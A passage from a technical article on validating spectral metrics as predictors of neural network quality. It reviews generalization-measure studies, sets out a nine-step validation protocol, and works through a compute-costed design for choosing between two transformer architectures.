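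|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.70 | 3.80 |
| 100 million | 2.95 | 3.01 |
| 1 billion | 2.58 | 2.57 |
| 10 billion | 2.39 | 2.32 |

A metric that correctly ranks A higher at 10 million parameters would be wrong at 10 billion if it still ranked A higher. Validating it on hundreds of 10-million-parameter models would not reveal this. The relation between the metric and quality can also change with size, as may have happened with effective rank in Kulkarni and colleagues' models.

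Short training runs are risky for the same reason. One collection that Städeli and colleagues studied had 192 ResNets of different widths, trained for 100 passes over their data. Their ranking by accuracy was further from the final ranking after 50 passes (tau 0.551) than after 10 (tau 0.814). Verma's two language-model designs also changed order at some sizes when he used more training data.

### Changing one setting at a time

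In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) used a design that deals with many of these problems. They chose three values for each of seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width) and trained a network for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. With repeats and a second dataset, they trained more than 10,000 networks and tested how well over 40 measures predicted the generalization gap.

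They stopped each run when the training loss reached 0.01, not after a fixed number of passes. Otherwise, a measure could predict the generalization gap by detecting how well a network had fitted its training data. The small remaining differences in training loss still had a correlation of about 0.15 with the gap.

A measure can raise its overall tau by detecting a single influential setting, so they also calculated a more demanding score, Ψ. They grouped networks that differ in only one setting, computed tau within each group, averaged the groups for each setting, and then averaged over the seven settings. A measure that detects depth perfectly and is otherwise random can have a Ψ of at most 1/7, or 0.14. In their data, such a measure had an overall tau of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11.

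To see what a good score would be, they also ranked the networks by their true generalization gaps plus random noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points. This ranking had a tau of 0.714 and a Ψ of 0.487. Many networks that differ in one setting have almost the same gap, so a Ψ of 0.3 is better than it sounds. A complexity measure built on spectral norms had a tau of −0.537 and a Ψ of −0.434, and it had the wrong sign for all seven settings.

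*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach but reports the worst comparison as well as the average, because an average can hide a complete failure. Suppose a measure orders two networks wrongly 10% of the time in nine comparisons and 100% of the time in a tenth. Its average error is only 19%, but someone who relied on it for a problem like the tenth comparison would always choose the wrong network.

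For each comparison, the researchers took two designs that differed in one setting, trained each with ten random seeds, and checked whether the measure correctly predicted which network in each of the 100 pairs had the larger generalization gap. They discarded pairs whose gaps differed by less than the noise. For width, this left only 328 of 4,000 comparisons, because width hardly affected the gap. If they had kept the rest, the measures' scores would mostly have reflected chance.

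They tested 24 measures, including products of spectral norms and of Frobenius norms but not the tail exponent. Every measure was wrong for all the seeds in at least one comparison. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, all of them did poorly on width and depth, and norms did best on the learning rate.

Whether to judge a metric by its worst case depends on the purpose. One consistent failure is a serious problem for a theory of why networks generalize, but a developer choosing a learning rate may accept a metric that is known to fail when depth varies. Results broken down by setting are therefore more useful to most people than the average or the worst case alone.

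*Position* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) proposes a further test: look for training changes that barely affect a network's error, and check whether a measure stays equally steady. Its main example is the path norm, a scale metric that combines the products of the weights along every route through a network. For a ResNet-50 trained on a small set of pictures to classify clothes, the path norm was about 10⁵ under ordinary gradient descent with momentum, about 0.1 under Adam at the same learning rate, and between 10⁵ and 10⁶ under Adam at a tenth of that rate, while the test error changed little.

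They also prove that, for networks whose predictions don't depend on the scale of their weights, two quite different learning-rate schedules can produce identical predictions at every step while the norms differ by orders of magnitude. Stability alone doesn't make a measure useful either. One popular measure changed little when they switched optimizers, but it gave nearly the same values for three datasets of very different difficulty.

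### A protocol for validating a spectral metric

The steps below put these lessons in the order in which a study would need them.

1. Write down the metric before looking at any results: the formula, the layers, the rule for averaging over layers, the software version and the sign it should have. Three metrics, four choices of layers, two averaging rules and two possible signs already give a researcher 48 chances to find a correlation. The plan should also state which models to exclude, such as runs that diverge, and what to do with layers that the software can't fit.

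2. Train every design on the same data, for the same number of tokens, with the same optimizer and with parameter counts within about 1% of one another. Each design should get the same number of trials to find a good learning rate, since one fixed rate may suit some designs better than others. Kulkarni and colleagues likewise advise comparing geometric metrics only between models with matched training settings. The rule of stopping at a fixed training loss doesn't suit language models, because developers usually want to know which design is better for the same amount of training.

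3. Use at least three seeds per design and average them. If the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference between two designs with three seeds each has a standard error of 0.008. A difference of 0.02 is then probably real. One of 0.005 is a tie, and no metric should get credit for predicting it.

4. Repeat some runs with harmless changes, such as a slightly different learning rate, and see how far the metric moves. If alpha moves by 0.4 when the loss stays the same, a difference of 0.3 between two architectures means nothing.

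5. Compare the metric with cheap alternatives: log parameter count, plain norms, the training settings themselves and the loss on a small held-out sample. Partial correlation can then show what the metric adds. The held-out sample is a strong competitor, especially if both models see the same tokens. If their losses on each token have a standard deviation of 3 and a correlation of 0.9, 100,000 shared tokens give the difference between the models with a standard error of 0.004, compared with 0.013 for separate samples. For a language model that sees each text only once, the training loss on each new batch is already a loss on unseen text, so the researcher gets this baseline for free.

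6. Report the correlation within each group of similar models as well as the pooled one, since pooling can reverse a trend. The report should include the worst group and how many models it contains.

7. Freeze everything and test the metric on a model family that played no part in choosing it, and then on models several times larger. At least three sizes are needed to see whether the relation strengthens, weakens or changes sign as models grow. If the metric fails, the researcher can revise it, but the revised version needs another new family.

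8. Start with held-out loss, which is the least noisy outcome, and only then move on to average benchmark scores and performance after fine-tuning. At that stage, measured loss becomes one of the baselines.

9. Change the spectrum directly and see whether quality changes. Adding the metric to the training objective is a tempting way to do this, but Jiang and colleagues explain why a failure would be hard to interpret. The extra term might make training harder, or the optimizer might already have the same effect. It is also possible for a metric to predict quality without influencing it. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with a support vector machine, a classic method for separating two classes. Its error doesn't depend on the length of its weight vector, but training ties that length to the difficulty of the data, so the length is informative. Someone who shortened the vector afterwards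 would improve the measure and leave the error unchanged. A metric like this could still help to rank models, but it would be a poor target for training.

Few groups have the resources for all nine steps. The first requires no resources, and the fifth requires few for anyone who has already trained the models. If a metric predicts quality less well than a small held-out sample does, and has no other advantage, the remaining steps are unnecessary.

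### A worked design for choosing between two architectures

Suppose a team has a standard transformer, A, and a new design, B. Its budget covers training small versions of both but only one large model. The small models' losses are already available, so a spectral metric is worth using only if it predicts more accurately than those losses which design will do better at the larger size.

A useless metric would be right about A and B half the time by chance, so the team needs to test the metric on many similar decisions. It could build 30 pairs of designs. Each pair would start from a different base model and change one component, such as the activation function or the way attention heads share keys and values. The team would train each design with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens, using three seeds, and once with 400 million parameters on 8 billion tokens.

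Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. On a GPU that sustains 50 trillion operations per second, a small run takes about 6.7 hours and a large one about 107. The 180 small runs and 60 large ones would take roughly 7,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 64 GPUs. That is too much compute for a single decision, but may be worthwhile for a group that makes such decisions often.

For each pair, the team computes the metric on the small models and checks whether the design with the better score also has the lower loss at 400 million parameters. Guessing would be right for 15 of the 30 pairs on average, and the metric must be right for at least 21 to be significantly better than guessing. A metric with a true success rate of 75% would pass this test about 80% of the time.

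Chance is an easy baseline to beat, however. If most new components make a model worse, a team that always keeps the standard one will usually be right. In Verma's ten comparisons, that rule would have been right eight times, compared with three for choosing the lower alpha. The small models' loss is an even harder baseline. The fairest test uses only the pairs on which the metric and that loss disagree. With ten such pairs, the metric would have to be right on at least nine to be significantly better.

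The success rate also ignores how costly the mistakes are, so the team should record the loss it gives up in each pair, which is the loss of the chosen design minus the loss of the better one. Here are five invented pairs and two invented metrics:

| Pair | Difference in loss between the designs | Given up with metric X | Given up with metric Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
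| 3 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Average | 0.046 | 0.006 | 0.024 |

Y picks the better model in four pairs out of five and X in only three, but Y's choices add four times as much loss relative to always picking the better model. Choosing at random would add 0.023 on average, so Y is slightly worse than chance by this measure. In Verma's five larger-data comparisons, choosing the design with the lower alpha would have meant a loss 16.7% higher on average than choosing the better design.

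Städeli and colleagues use a similar score for the related decision of when to stop weak training runs. The score is the final accuracy lost because the best run was among those stopped. In their three collections with the widest range of accuracies, stopping the runs with the lowest current accuracy lost 6.4 percentage points on average. Using a predictor based on the history of accuracy and loss reduced this to 0.51 points, and adding simple statistics of the weights reduced it to 0.17. In their six more uniform collections, stopping runs by current accuracy lost only about half a point, and no predictor improved on that by more than 0.13 points.

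This is the most encouraging recent result for weight-based selection, but most of the gain came from the training history. The weight statistics may also have revealed the width of each network, which was the main difference between networks in two of the three collections. Städeli and colleagues say that a baseline with direct access to the configuration is needed to separate this effect from any other information the weights carry. They also found that a predictor with smaller errors doesn't always choose better runs, because errors matter only when they change which runs survive.

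If the metric passes, the team can apply it to three seeds of A and three of B. If the metric differs between the designs by no more than it shifts under a harmless change in the learning rate, the result is inconclusive, and the team should go by the small models' loss. The team should also occasionally train the rejected design at the larger size. Otherwise, it won't find out when that design would have been better.
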